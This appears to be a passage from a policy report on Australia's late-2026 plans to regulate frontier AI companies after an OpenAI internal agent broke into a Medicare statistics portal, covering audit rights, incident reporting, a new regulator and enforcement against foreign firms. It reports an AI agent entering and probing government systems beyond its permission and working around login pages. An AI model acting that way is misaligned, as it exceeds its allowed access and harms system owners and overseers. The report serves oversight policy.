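An audit law could remove much of the uncertainty. It could allow employees to answer auditors' questions and show them relevant documents, bar the company from punishing employees who do so, and give auditors the right to interview employees without a manager present. Without such protection, a resident expert working beside the safety team might hear less from them than from a former employee. The company could still discipline someone who sent secret files to a private email address.

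### What would a legal right of access add?

Voluntary access has worked better than a sceptic might have expected. OpenAI allowed a 91-page account of its agents' misconduct, and Anthropic let METR publish criticism of its risk reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Six METR staff received office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

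This is close to what the Australian committee proposed three days earlier. The main differences are that Anthropic chose the evaluators and can end the arrangement, and that METR has no duty to report to Australia.

The Medicare incident shows why these differences matter. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The outside investigators were back on OpenAI's premises on 15 and 16 August to study the Hugging Face attack, but the period they had agreed to examine began a week after the Medicare entry, and other targets were outside their scope. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 25 days after they left. Nothing suggests that the investigators knew about the Medicare incident. If they had had a legal right to read all incident records, those limits would not have bound them.

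A legal right would also have let METR finish the check that Anthropic dropped. An auditor could pass redacted evidence to a government in confidence, even if the public never saw it. An auditor who had written a harsh report could return the following month without an invitation. This right would matter most at companies with something to hide, which are the least likely to volunteer for an audit.

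OpenAI gave METR much more data than it had first planned to, and its researchers made time during a busy week to explain it. A company acting only because the law requires it might instead send every request to its lawyers and hand over the minimum, so METR's concern about discouraging voluntary disclosure is reasonable. The best arrangement would probably set a legal minimum and leave room for companies to offer more.

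The law would not make the work itself much easier. The Hugging Face investigators had OpenAI's help and could use its AI models, but they still understood only part of one incident.

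## How much of the proposal did the government adopt in November 2026?

The government adopted part of the proposal. On 10 November 2026, four weeks after the committee sent its letter, Albanese announced that frontier AI companies would have to let independent evaluators test their models. He also promised a new AI Safety Regulator to enforce this duty and several others. But press reports of his plan do not mention the committee's main idea, which was to place experts inside the companies. The duties will not be binding until Parliament passes a law.

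The government issued two media releases that day. "New Australian AI safety and security protections" announced the duties and the regulator, and promised legislation. "Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents" covered the rapid review of the Medicare incident. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though several commit officials only to considering an issue.

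It is hard to tell how much the committee's letter influenced the plan. Albanese had promised mandatory AI standards in July and commissioned the rapid review in September, so he was already moving in this direction. But the measures he described in July did not include independent evaluation, and his office had seen a draft of the letter.

### The six duties

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), drawing on a report in The Guardian, lists six obligations for frontier AI companies:

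- maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

Security controls could include protection against model theft and barriers that keep an agent away from outside computers. Because the duty applies to "all stages", it would cover internal models such as the one that entered the Medicare portal, if the law applies to a company's overseas work.

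White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the duty on serious risks would require companies to conduct risk assessments. A useful assessment of an internal research agent would cover which websites the agent can reach, what it does when a site refuses a request, and who would notice. A company that assesses itself can still choose flattering words, as Anthropic did in the public version of its August risk report.

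A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. Publishing the framework lets outsiders check whether the company does what it promised. This only helps if the promises are adequate, and the government has not said whether the regulator could reject a weak framework.

The last duty suggests that the law would set general obligations and leave the details to standards that officials can revise. That makes sense because a test can go out of date within months, though companies may fairly complain that they cannot know what they will have to do in two years.

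### Would the duties have covered the Medicare incident?

A reporter asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, and he did not answer directly, according to The Guardian. The laws had not yet been drafted, but it is possible to say which duties would have mattered.

Notification is the easiest part to judge. "Rapidly" does not set a deadline, but Australian law already sets some for reporting cyber incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, must report the most serious incidents within 12 hours and many others within 72. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. A 72-hour limit starting that day would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

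A deadline of this kind starts only when the company learns of a problem, which gives careless companies an advantage. The duty to maintain security controls could address this if the standards require companies to monitor their internal agents, because failing to notice a problem would then also be a breach.

The law would also need to define an incident. If the definition covers only successful intrusions, OpenAI could again treat a failed attempt, like the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, as too minor to report.

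Independent evaluation would have helped only if it covered unreleased models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of "their AI models", which, read literally, includes unreleased ones. A company's lawyers would probably argue for a narrower reading, but Parliament could settle the question with one sentence in the act.

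### Who would be covered, and who would enforce it?

The standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models.

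That wording is too vague for a court to apply. A company whose best model only matches what the leaders sold last year might not qualify, even though its agents could break into a weak government website just as easily. The law will need a measurable test, and someone will have to update it as models improve. "Operate" also needs a definition, because a foreign company can serve Australian customers without an office in the country.

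The regulator is a bigger policy change than the duties. In July the government still expected existing agencies to share the work. By November Albanese wanted a dedicated regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Unlike the Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests models and advises, this regulator could punish a company that refused to cooperate.

The government did not explain what investigative powers the regulator would have, and these may matter more than the fines. Australia's competition regulator, for example, can compel a company to produce documents and answer questions. An AI regulator with the same powers could demand an agent's activity logs after an incident. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the company's account, as Services Australia did.

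The government also did not put a figure on the penalties. Toby Walsh told The Guardian that fines had failed with technology companies, which are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He wanted the people who run them to face criminal liability. He is right that a fixed fine can become a business expense, but Parliament can make fines harder to absorb by tying them to a company's size. Under Australia's privacy law, for example, the maximum penalty for a serious breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If a court cannot calculate the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach instead.

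### When could the duties take effect?

Albanese's government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, but EconoTimes noted that it had not set a date as of 10 November. Reuters reported that the safety duties would form part of the wider AI legislation promised in July. According to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, that legislation was expected to reach Parliament in early 2027, with the new Office of AI drafting the standards. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet*, the communiqué from a later meeting of federal, state and territory leaders, refers to developing national laws "by early 2027".

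After developing the law, the government still has to introduce it, pass it and bring it into force. Labor does not have a majority in the Senate, so it will need votes from the Coalition or the Greens. The government then has to set up the regulator, hire people who understand frontier models and finish the standards. Companies usually get some time to comply. Even if nothing goes wrong, an evaluator is unlikely to use the new law to examine a model before the second half of 2027.

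Combining the safety duties with other AI legislation could delay them. The July plan also covered the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian creators, and both subjects have well-organised lobbies. A senator who supports independent evaluation might still vote against a bill because of how it treats copyright. The government could avoid this by putting the safety duties in a separate bill.

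Until the law is in force, OpenAI's assurance that it will now report such incidents immediately remains a voluntary promise.

### What the rapid review recommended

The rapid review's recommendations fall into four broad groups: working with AI companies, giving them reasons to develop AI safely, preparing the government for AI-related crises, and improving its cyber security. The table lists five that concern the companies, with the wording that determines how much each requires.

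| Recommendation | Operative words | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "strengthen", "engage", "explore" | Exchange of information with frontier companies, contact with OpenAI's Australian Taskforce, and staff exchanges |
| 2 | "continue to encourage" | Research, training and safety work by frontier companies in Australia |
| 3 | "consider" | Mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour |
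| 4 | "explore options" | Timely reporting of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who disclose them |
| 8 | "consider options" | Reform of the criminal law |

A government that accepts a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting could study the idea for six months, reject it, and still have followed the recommendation. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no reporting rule or start date.

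Albanese went further than the review on reporting, telling reporters the same day that the new standards would require companies to notify the government. The government made no similar promise about the recommendation on criminal law, so "consider" still accurately describes its position there.

Recommendation 4 addresses the incentive for companies that expect a penalty to describe an incident as narrowly as they can, or to decide that it was not an incident. PM&C suggests protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents, similar to Australia's "Limited Use" rules for cyber security. Those rules restrict what certain agencies may do with information that a company volunteers after a cyber attack. In general, a regulator cannot use a company's own report to penalise the company, but it can still investigate and obtain the same facts by other means.

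Protection would suit near misses especially well. Suppose an agent tries a stolen password on a hospital's system, but the password has expired. Nobody is harmed and outsiders may never find out, so the government depends on the company to report it. Protection makes less sense for a company that hid a serious break-in for months. Parliament would have to decide which incidents qualify.

The proposal for staff exchanges comes closest to the committee's idea of putting people inside companies. In recommendation 1, PM&C advises the government to "explore secondments, personnel exchanges and technical placements with frontier AI firms". For example, an officer from the Signals Directorate might spend six months with OpenAI's security team. Such an officer would have known not to send news of the Medicare incident to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

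A company that hosts a government employee on secondment can usually decide what they work on, ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement and end the placement. The employee would be there to learn and build contacts, and PM&C lists the exchanges under engagement and information sharing. An auditor, however, needs the right to ask unwelcome questions and a duty to report the answers. Exchanges can also place company staff in government. They would bring scarce skills, but the government would have to keep them away from decisions about their employer.

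PM&C presents recommendation 2 as a way to "maximise leverage" with frontier companies. A company with researchers and data centres in Australia has more to lose if it falls out with the government. But the government would also have more to lose if the company left, so the company could gain leverage over the government.

The review's advice on the government's own conduct is less controversial. PM&C calls for technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator to share information faster, so that someone considers the wider implications of an odd incident early. It also wants agencies to rethink their crisis plans, because AI may change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyber attacks. An agency planning for power disruptions, for instance, may need to consider an AI agent as a possible cause.

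On cyber security, PM&C recommends using more AI in defence and continuing to move government data into secure, centralised systems. Centralisation would leave fewer forgotten websites like the Medicare statistics portal, but an intruder who got into a central system could reach more data. The government has followed the committee's request for an immediate review of the protections on government data more closely than any other part of its advice.

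The government published only the review's recommendations on 10 November and released the full text later. Until then, readers could see what PM&C advised but not its account of what officials had done wrong. This was awkward because the government had just complained about OpenAI's slow and incomplete disclosure.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Recommendation 8 is that the Attorney-General's Department consult the Australian Federal Police and other agencies about changes to the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which might apply to a company that knowingly deceived the regulator. The other is a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if its AI model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as Bot Mutiny quotes the recommendation.

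The second option addresses a gap that the Medicare incident exposed. Australia's computer crime offences generally depend on what a person intended or knew. For example, a person who knowingly enters a restricted system without permission commits a crime. But an AI agent is not a person in law, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known what the agent was doing at the time. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should not be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

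Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, even if its managers didn't know. The company can defend itself by proving it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The trial is then mostly about the company's precautions, which are easier to establish than its state of mind.

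An AI version would be harder to apply. Bribery is a fairly definite act, but "harmful conduct" by a model could be anything from hacking a hospital to giving bad tax advice. Courts also have some idea of what a decent anti-bribery programme looks like, while AI companies are still arguing about what counts as adequate monitoring of an agent. The recommendation does not settle whether the company would have to prove that its steps were reasonable or the prosecution would have to prove that they were not. The burden of proof could decide the outcome of a case that depends on millions of pages of training records.

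The offence could encourage companies to bring in outside auditors, because a thorough audit would be good evidence that they had taken reasonable steps. It could also lead them to seek the most lenient auditor. The effect would depend largely on whether the regulator approved the auditors.

As described, the new offence would apply to the company, so it would not create the personal liability Walsh wants. Prison is a strong deterrent because executives would serve the sentence themselves, whereas shareholders pay a company's fine. But the threat of prison could also discourage reporting, since an engineer who might be jailed over an incident report would probably call a lawyer before calling the government. The reporting protections in recommendation 4 would therefore have to take effect before personal liability, or at the same time.

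### The committee's final report

The committee published its final report on about 24 November, two weeks after Albanese's announcement. It supported the AI Safety Regulator and noted that the Prime Minister had already proposed one, according to Dynamic Business. It again recommended a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Parliament could set this up without a new act, since it created the joint select committee in August by resolutions of both houses.

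Neither Dynamic Business nor Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* mentions independent experts inside companies. The Telecompaper article does report that the committee wanted conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. In October the committee had proposed one such condition, that the security agencies get early access to new models. Both articles are short and neither is mainly about safety, so the omission is weak evidence that the committee dropped the audit proposal. It does suggest that the proposal was not prominent in the report, which had more than 40 recommendations.

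Most of the recommendations the press covered were about the economy. The committee supported more data centres and a domestic capability to train frontier models. It wanted some computing capacity reserved for Australian use, and national standards for data centres' effects on energy and water. On copyright, it moved from asking for a review to recommending a mechanism to help creators get paid, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

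The committee also heard evidence that employees often feel managers impose AI on them, and recommended that employers consult staff before introducing it. It asked the government, in recommendation 44, to work with unions and industry so that businesses and workers both gain from AI, especially in small and medium-sized firms.

David Pocock's dissent was the main objection from inside Parliament. He complained that the major parties favoured foreign AI companies. These recommendations help explain his complaint, because the report endorsed both a regulator and the investment that the regulator might deter.

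Businesses were mostly positive. Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* collected responses from five technology executives, and several called the recommendations a solid start if the government acts on them. Charlie Farah of the data analytics company Qlik welcomed the attention to data governance, the rules for how an organisation stores and uses data. Simon Crow of the payroll company ADP focused on consultation and training. He cited ADP research showing that 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week but only 13% expect it to improve their job responsibilities in the coming year.

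These executives work for companies that sell business software and services. None of their firms would have to admit an auditor under a law on frontier AI, so their approval is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would respond to such a law. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee in October that they supported mandatory incident reporting, the part of the government's plan they are least likely to resist.

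The government now has the committee's recommendations. It took sixteen months to respond to the previous Senate committee on AI, and a similar wait would push this response into 2028. The legislation will probably show sooner which recommendations the government accepts.

### Testing a model or watching a company

The table compares the committee's original audit proposal with what followed.

| | The letter, 12 October | The government's plan, 10 November | The final report, November |
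|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Independent experts whom the government places in companies | Independent evaluators; who chooses them is undecided | A regulator; press accounts mention no resident experts |
| What do they check? | The company's safety findings and incidents | The company's models | Not specified in press accounts |
| With what access? | A presence inside the company; access to systems not specified | Enough to evaluate models; details not specified | Not specified in press accounts |
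| Who receives the results? | Presumably the government | The government receives incident notices from companies; the recipient of evaluations is not specified | A standing parliamentary committee would monitor AI in general |
| Is it binding? | No, advice only | Not until Parliament passes a law | No, advice only |

A model evaluation can show that an agent tends to look for ways around login pages, but an expert inside the company could discover, for example, that an agent had done this, that the alert went to an engineer on leave, and that nobody had told the website's owner. Testing the model would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare incident sooner.

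The government's plan relies on mandatory notification to fill this gap. That should work when a company recognises an incident and wants to obey the law, but it works less well when staff misjudge what they have found or do not want to find out.

The effect of a duty to "allow independent evaluation" will depend largely on how Parliament defines the phrase. A company could satisfy a loosely worded duty by letting evaluators of its choice use its public chatbot for a week. A stricter law could give evaluators unreleased models with the safeguards turned off, several months to test them, and the right to publish. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have already said they will host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. If the Australian law requires less, it will mainly affect companies that have made no such promise.

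There are sensible reasons to begin with models. Few auditors are qualified, and evaluating a model takes less of their time and exposes fewer trade secrets than placing them permanently with a company's safety team. A new regulator that lacks the staff to enforce an ambitious duty might also do better with a modest one that it can enforce.

The regulator could still get much of what the committee wanted if the law defined evaluation broadly. Evaluators would need the right to read incident records and interview staff, and they would have to report anything serious to the regulator. They would not need to be based permanently at the company at first. An evaluator who visited OpenAI in late August and had access to its incident records could have found the Medicare entry before OpenAI reported it.

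## Can Australia make foreign AI companies accept auditors?

Parliament can pass a law requiring OpenAI to admit an auditor, but Australian officials cannot force entry to its offices in San Francisco. The leading developers are mostly American, and most of the staff and records an auditor would need are in the United States.

Australia therefore has to make refusing an audit worse for a company than accepting one. Acting alone, it could probably enforce a duty to report incidents, but placing a resident expert in a company's American headquarters would be much harder without the company's cooperation or help from other countries.

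### How far Australian law reaches

Countries often pass laws about what people and companies do abroad. But under international law, one country's officials generally may not search premises or seize records in another country without that country's permission. An auditor can still enter if the company agrees, and Australia could make that agreement a condition of doing business in Australia.

Australia already does something similar with medicines. Its medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, inspects overseas factories that supply Australian patients. A manufacturer in India can refuse an inspection, but it then risks losing the clearance it needs to sell in Australia. The regulator also accepts inspections by foreign counterparts it trusts, so it doesn't have to visit every factory itself.

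The comparison works less well for AI agents. Banning an uninspected medicine keeps it away from Australian patients, but banning ChatGPT would not have kept OpenAI's internal agent out of the Medicare portal, because the agent needed only an internet connection. A ban would still put pressure on the company.

An audit also doesn't have to take place entirely in California. *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, a page from Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies with operations in Australia. OpenAI could give an auditor a secure computer in Sydney that shows the same incident records its Californian staff see. The auditor would still need to visit headquarters occasionally, at least to check that the Sydney computer shows all the records.

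### Data centres and training

A company that wants to build a data centre in Australia needs land, electricity and government approvals, which gives the government leverage. So far the government has used that leverage mostly to protect the power grid and water supply.

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) asks companies to serve the national interest, support the energy transition, use water efficiently, train workers and contribute to local research. It applies to new or expanded large facilities. In federal assessments, the government prioritises proposals that meet these expectations and deprioritises energy-intensive proposals that don't. The document doesn't mention testing models or admitting auditors.

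The law firm HWL Ebsworth points out in *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* that the expectations are also not legally binding. But a developer that ignores them may wait longer for a decision, and a company racing its competitors may care more about a six-month delay than about a fine.

The government could add an audit condition when it turns the expectations into law. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in *AI in Australia's interests* that the planned AI standards would build on those expectations. A condition might require any company that trains a frontier model in an Australian data centre to let an approved auditor examine the training records, wherever the company keeps them. Otherwise, an auditor could be allowed to inspect a data centre in Sydney but not the useful logs stored in California.

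The investment at stake is large. Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for ‘national interest’ data centres* cites an estimate by the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor, that the industry will attract A$85–135 billion within a decade. Amazon has announced that it will spend A$20 billion on Australian data centres from 2025 to 2029. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with NextDC, an Australian data centre company, about a A$7 billion campus in western Sydney. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Australian government in 2026 covering safety research and joint evaluations. Such memoranda are usually not binding, so the totals overstate what the companies have committed.

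An audit condition is harder to apply when an AI developer rents space in a data centre, as in the arrangement with NextDC, because the data centre's owner applies for the approvals. The government would have to make the owner pass the condition on to its tenant, or license the training directly.

Companies also want changes to copyright law. Anthropic told the committee that copyright restrictions were preventing it from training models in Australia and asked for targeted exemptions. Webb and colleagues call copyright a "critical dependency" for AI training and the data centre investment that would come with it. The government could offer an exemption in return for audits, but writers and musicians would then lose some copyright protection for the sake of AI safety. Albanese would also have to reverse his July refusal of such an exemption.

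The government's power over a company depends on when it imposes any of these conditions. Before construction, the company can take its money to another country. Afterwards, it has buildings and grid connections that it cannot move, although it can move the chips and decline to expand. Waiting would therefore give the government more power, but investors would reasonably complain that it had changed the terms, so it should announce an audit condition before companies commit their money.

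Like the committee's early-access proposal, even a strict audit condition would miss a company that trains all its models elsewhere.

### Government contracts and the Australian market

The government can seek audits through its own purchasing contracts without waiting for Parliament. A department's contract for an AI service could allow an approved auditor to read the developer's incident records, and allow the department to cancel if the developer refuses. Agencies often buy AI through another company's software, so the contract would need to bind the developer as well as the seller.

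AI companies want this business. In its submission to the committee, Anthropic urged Australia to adopt frontier models faster for defence and national security, arguing that hostile governments and criminals were already using such models in attacks. But if Anthropic is right, Australia also needs the models, and a defence department that depends on one will hesitate to cancel the contract.

An audit clause would not need to bypass free trade agreements, unlike the preference for local suppliers that Hendry reported. Australia's trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2005, generally forbids discrimination against American suppliers in the purchases it covers. A clause that applied equally to all suppliers, whatever their nationality, would be much easier to defend than a preference for Australian ones.

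Parliament could apply more pressure by making independent evaluation a condition of selling AI services anywhere in Australia and letting the regulator suspend sales by any company that refuses.

Australia has about 28 million people, roughly a third of 1% of the world's population. They are richer than average, which makes them more valuable customers, but no frontier company depends on them. A suspension would also hurt Australian businesses that rely on the product, probably within hours, so a minister would be reluctant to order one over a disputed request for documents. The regulator also needs smaller sanctions, such as barring a company from new government contracts or delaying its next model's release in Australia.

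### Subsidiaries, fines and criminal charges

A foreign company can break Australian law without having an office in the country. Valve, an American company that sells video games online, argued that Australian consumer law did not govern its sales to Australians. The Federal Court disagreed and fined it A$3 million in 2016 for misleading customers about refunds. Valve lost its appeal, and the High Court declined to hear the case.

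Collecting a fine is harder if the company refuses to pay, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. Australia would have to look for assets within its reach, such as money in Australian bank accounts or payments that Australian customers owe the company. For a company that expects to keep selling in Australia, paying is usually simpler than a long dispute.

A local subsidiary gives the regulator someone to serve with legal papers, but it may employ only sales staff and hold few assets. It is also legally separate from its American parent and may have no power to open the parent's records. Parliament could fine the subsidiary when the parent refuses an audit. Requiring every developer to set up a subsidiary would be harder, because the trade agreement generally bars either country from demanding a local office as a condition of selling services across the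 border. The agreement has exceptions, including one for essential security, but the two governments might disagree about whether an AI audit qualifies.

Criminal law would be the least effective way to make foreign AI companies admit auditors. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would punish a company after its model had done harm. A court can convict a foreign company but cannot imprison it. Extraditing an executive generally requires conduct that is a serious crime in both countries, and refusing to admit an Australian auditor is not a crime in California.

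### What happened when Australia took on technology companies before

Australia has more experience of imposing rules on foreign companies than most countries its size. Its record is mixed, and it was most successful when companies could comply by changing what they did in Australia.

In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X Corp, the owner of the social network X, to remove 65 posts containing video of the attack. X blocked the posts in Australia, but people there could still see them with software that disguises their location. The commissioner wanted the posts hidden worldwide.

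The Federal Court granted a temporary order but refused to extend it in May. The judge, Geoffrey Kennett, thought the law's requirement to take "all reasonable steps" did not include deciding what people in other countries could see. The court also had expert evidence that an American court would very probably refuse to enforce the order. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

An audit would interfere less with other countries, since it would not change what an American can read. But a company could use the same arguments against an order to open its Californian offices to auditors, especially if Parliament's wording left any doubt about the duty's scope. The law should state expressly that it covers models, records and staff overseas.

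The commissioner won a less famous case against X. In February 2023 she required the company, then called Twitter, to answer questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. She found its answers inadequate and fined it A$610,500. X argued that the duty to answer had lapsed when Twitter merged into X Corp, a Nevada company. It lost in the Federal Court in 2024 and on appeal in July 2025. The courts held a foreign company to a duty to give the regulator information, but the appeal ruling came 29 months after the commissioner's request, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

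The dispute over the *news bargaining code* shows what can happen when companies threaten to leave Australia. In 2021 Parliament passed a law that could force large platforms to negotiate payments to Australian news publishers, with an arbitrator setting the price if talks failed. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Facebook blocked news there for about a week, and the block also took down pages run by health departments and emergency services.

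The government softened the law, agreeing to consider a platform's existing deals before applying the code to it. Facebook restored the news, Google stayed, and both signed deals. Rod Sims, then head of the competition regulator, estimated that these were worth more than A$200 million a year in total. The government never formally applied the code to either company. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals, and the government began to design a charge that platforms could reduce by paying publishers.

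The threat of a law produced payments within months, which is encouraging for audits in the short term. But the payments depended on companies wanting to avoid the code, and Meta stopped paying when it no longer thought the deals were worthwhile. Audit agreements that companies sign to avoid legislation could end the same way, so Parliament should still pass the legislation.

Since December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. None of the major platforms left Australia. By mid-January they had restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government, though some children evaded the age checks. According to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026), Albanese met Apple's executive chair, Tim Cook, in California, and said in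 September that Apple had worked to support Australia's online safety laws and that Cook had called the country's social media policies world-leading.

The age limit shows that global companies will build something specifically for Australia when the law is clear and the fines are large. But it required less of them than an audit would, because they could keep their American offices closed to the regulator and treat Australian accounts differently from the rest. A training run, by contrast, has no separate Australian part that a company could open to auditors alone.

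### A duty to report and a right of entry

These precedents suggest treating reporting and entry as separate legal problems. The table also includes a duty to hand over records, which falls between the two.

| Duty | What the company must do | How Australia would discover a breach | How the company might resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Send a notice, from anywhere | Through a victim, a researcher or an employee, and perhaps never | Decide that the event was too minor to count |
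| Hand over records | Send copies, or show them in Australia | By noticing gaps, if it knows what to ask for | Claim that they are secret or that foreign law protects them |
| Admit an auditor | Open its offices or internal systems | At once, when the company refuses | Delay, narrow the access or go to court |

Australia can enforce a reporting duty without sending officials to the United States. If OpenAI misses the deadline, the regulator can seek a fine in an Australian court, using the date on OpenAI's incident record as evidence. This would have worked reasonably well in the Medicare case once the company disclosed what had happened.

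But the regulator can enforce a duty to report incidents only if it knows that one happened. When a company reports nothing, the regulator can't tell whether it had no incidents, overlooked them or hid them. When a company refuses an auditor, the refusal is obvious and the regulator can respond the same day. A right of entry is harder to enforce than the duty to report, but it would help Australia check whether companies were obeying that duty.

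Australia could therefore start with required reporting and a power to demand records, and make entry for auditors a condition of contracts and market access. It should not wait until it can enforce all three measures equally well.

### Would the companies leave?

Google told the committee that existing laws covered AI and that regulation should proceed sector by sector. It warned that separate Australian rules could isolate the country from international standards and delay its access to new technology. Google and Microsoft both argued that over-regulation could discourage investors and reduce Australia's productivity gains from AI.

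A company could carry out a threat to withdraw from Australia without announcing it, for example by releasing a new model there three months late or leaving out the features that need an audit. In November Google said a new Australian internet safety bill could cut off under-18s from Gmail, according to a headline that ran alongside iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. That dispute is about a different law, but it shows that companies still argue by warning that people could lose a service.

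The news code is a reason to take these warnings seriously, but not at face value. Google threatened to leave and then stayed, but Facebook did block news. An AI company would also consider that if it accepts Australian auditors, twenty other countries may ask for the same. It might give up some Australian revenue to discourage them.

Data centre investors can also wait or build elsewhere. In *From Principles to Power Points*, Clayton Utz expects the new energy and water obligations to make some investors more cautious and delay their final decisions. These obligations include paying for grid connections and adding at least as much power to the grid as a data centre uses. An audit would probably cost far less than a new power supply, so it is unlikely to decide where a company builds unless the company fears the audit would expose its trade secrets.

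Australia can also offer AI companies an attractive place for data centres in return. It ranked second in the world for data centre investment appeal in 2024 and has more than 250 facilities, according to *Can Australia’s grid keep pace with the data centre boom*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. The article credits renewable energy, political stability and closeness to Asian markets, among other things. An audit law would not take these away. But the ranking covers data centres in general, and a company can more easily train a frontier model on another continent than serve Sydney's banks from there.

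The government may weaken its bargaining position by wanting the investment too much. CPA quotes David Pocock accusing the major parties of "rushing for the investment sugar hit". Parliament could put the audit duty in an act, so that a minister cannot bargain it away in private talks with one company.

### Would the United States object?

In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and to limit their access to American technology and chips. The limits matter more than the tariffs because Australia's planned AI data centres would need American chips. A trade dispute could therefore prevent the investment that was supposed to give Australia leverage.

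Trump has also shown little interest in slowing AI down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, according to Information Age. His government might see foreign inspectors in American laboratories as a security risk. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so the US government may be able to restrict what an Australian auditor sees even if the company is willing to show it.

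Australia would be in a stronger position if its law covered every frontier developer, including Chinese ones, and required only the information needed for safety. Australia could also appoint American auditors. A team from METR in Berkeley would raise fewer security concerns than officers from the Australian Signals Directorate, though it would need permission to send its findings to Canberra. Trump might still reject the law, because it would mostly affect American companies even if it treated every country alike.

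Reporting is less likely to cause a dispute. An American official would find it hard to object to OpenAI telling a friendly government that the company's agent had broken into that government's website.

### Acting with other countries

In September Albanese signed a joint statement with the leaders of Finland, Norway, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission, calling for AI to remain under human "direction, oversight and control". The statement did not set up shared audits, but a company could give up Australian customers much more easily than it could give up customers in all the signatories' markets. The European Union, Canada, Norway, Singapore and Australia together have about 530 million people, roughly nineteen times Australia's population.

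They could agree on one audit that every member recognises, as medicines regulators do with factory inspections. The company would admit one team instead of six, fewer people would see its secrets, and the scarce auditors could cover more companies. This would also satisfy much of the business lobby. Andrew McKellar, chief executive of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, told The Queenslander that any Australian standard should follow "an aligned international approach".

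Recognising foreign audits has its own risks. An auditor working to a European list of questions might not look for attacks on Australian websites, and confidentiality rules might stop it from warning Services Australia. Before recognising an audit, Australia should insist that it covers internal agents and that the auditor can report threats to Australian systems directly to the Australian government. Australia may also have to wait for its partners to fill gaps in their own rules. Britain is an obvious candidate, but in November its Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers for model access among the gaps in British rules.

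Some companies may accept auditors without much pressure. Anthropic supports mandatory incident reporting and has called on governments, including Australia's, to impose safety obligations on AI companies. Australia could now ask Anthropic and OpenAI to let the outside evaluators they have promised to host report incidents that affect Australian systems. This would need only the companies' agreement, and their answer would show, before Parliament votes on a bill, how far their support for regulation extends.

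## How do other governments check AI companies?

As of December 2026, the European Union has the strongest binding rules, including one that lets it appoint outside experts to examine a frontier model. California requires companies to publish how they manage risk and to report the worst incidents, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The US federal government and Britain still depend mostly on companies' cooperation. None of these governments requires companies to host resident experts, though Britain's prime minister raised the idea on 30 November, seven weeks after the Australian letter.

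### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can contest this, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below that threshold. American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU must also follow these rules and appoint a representative there.

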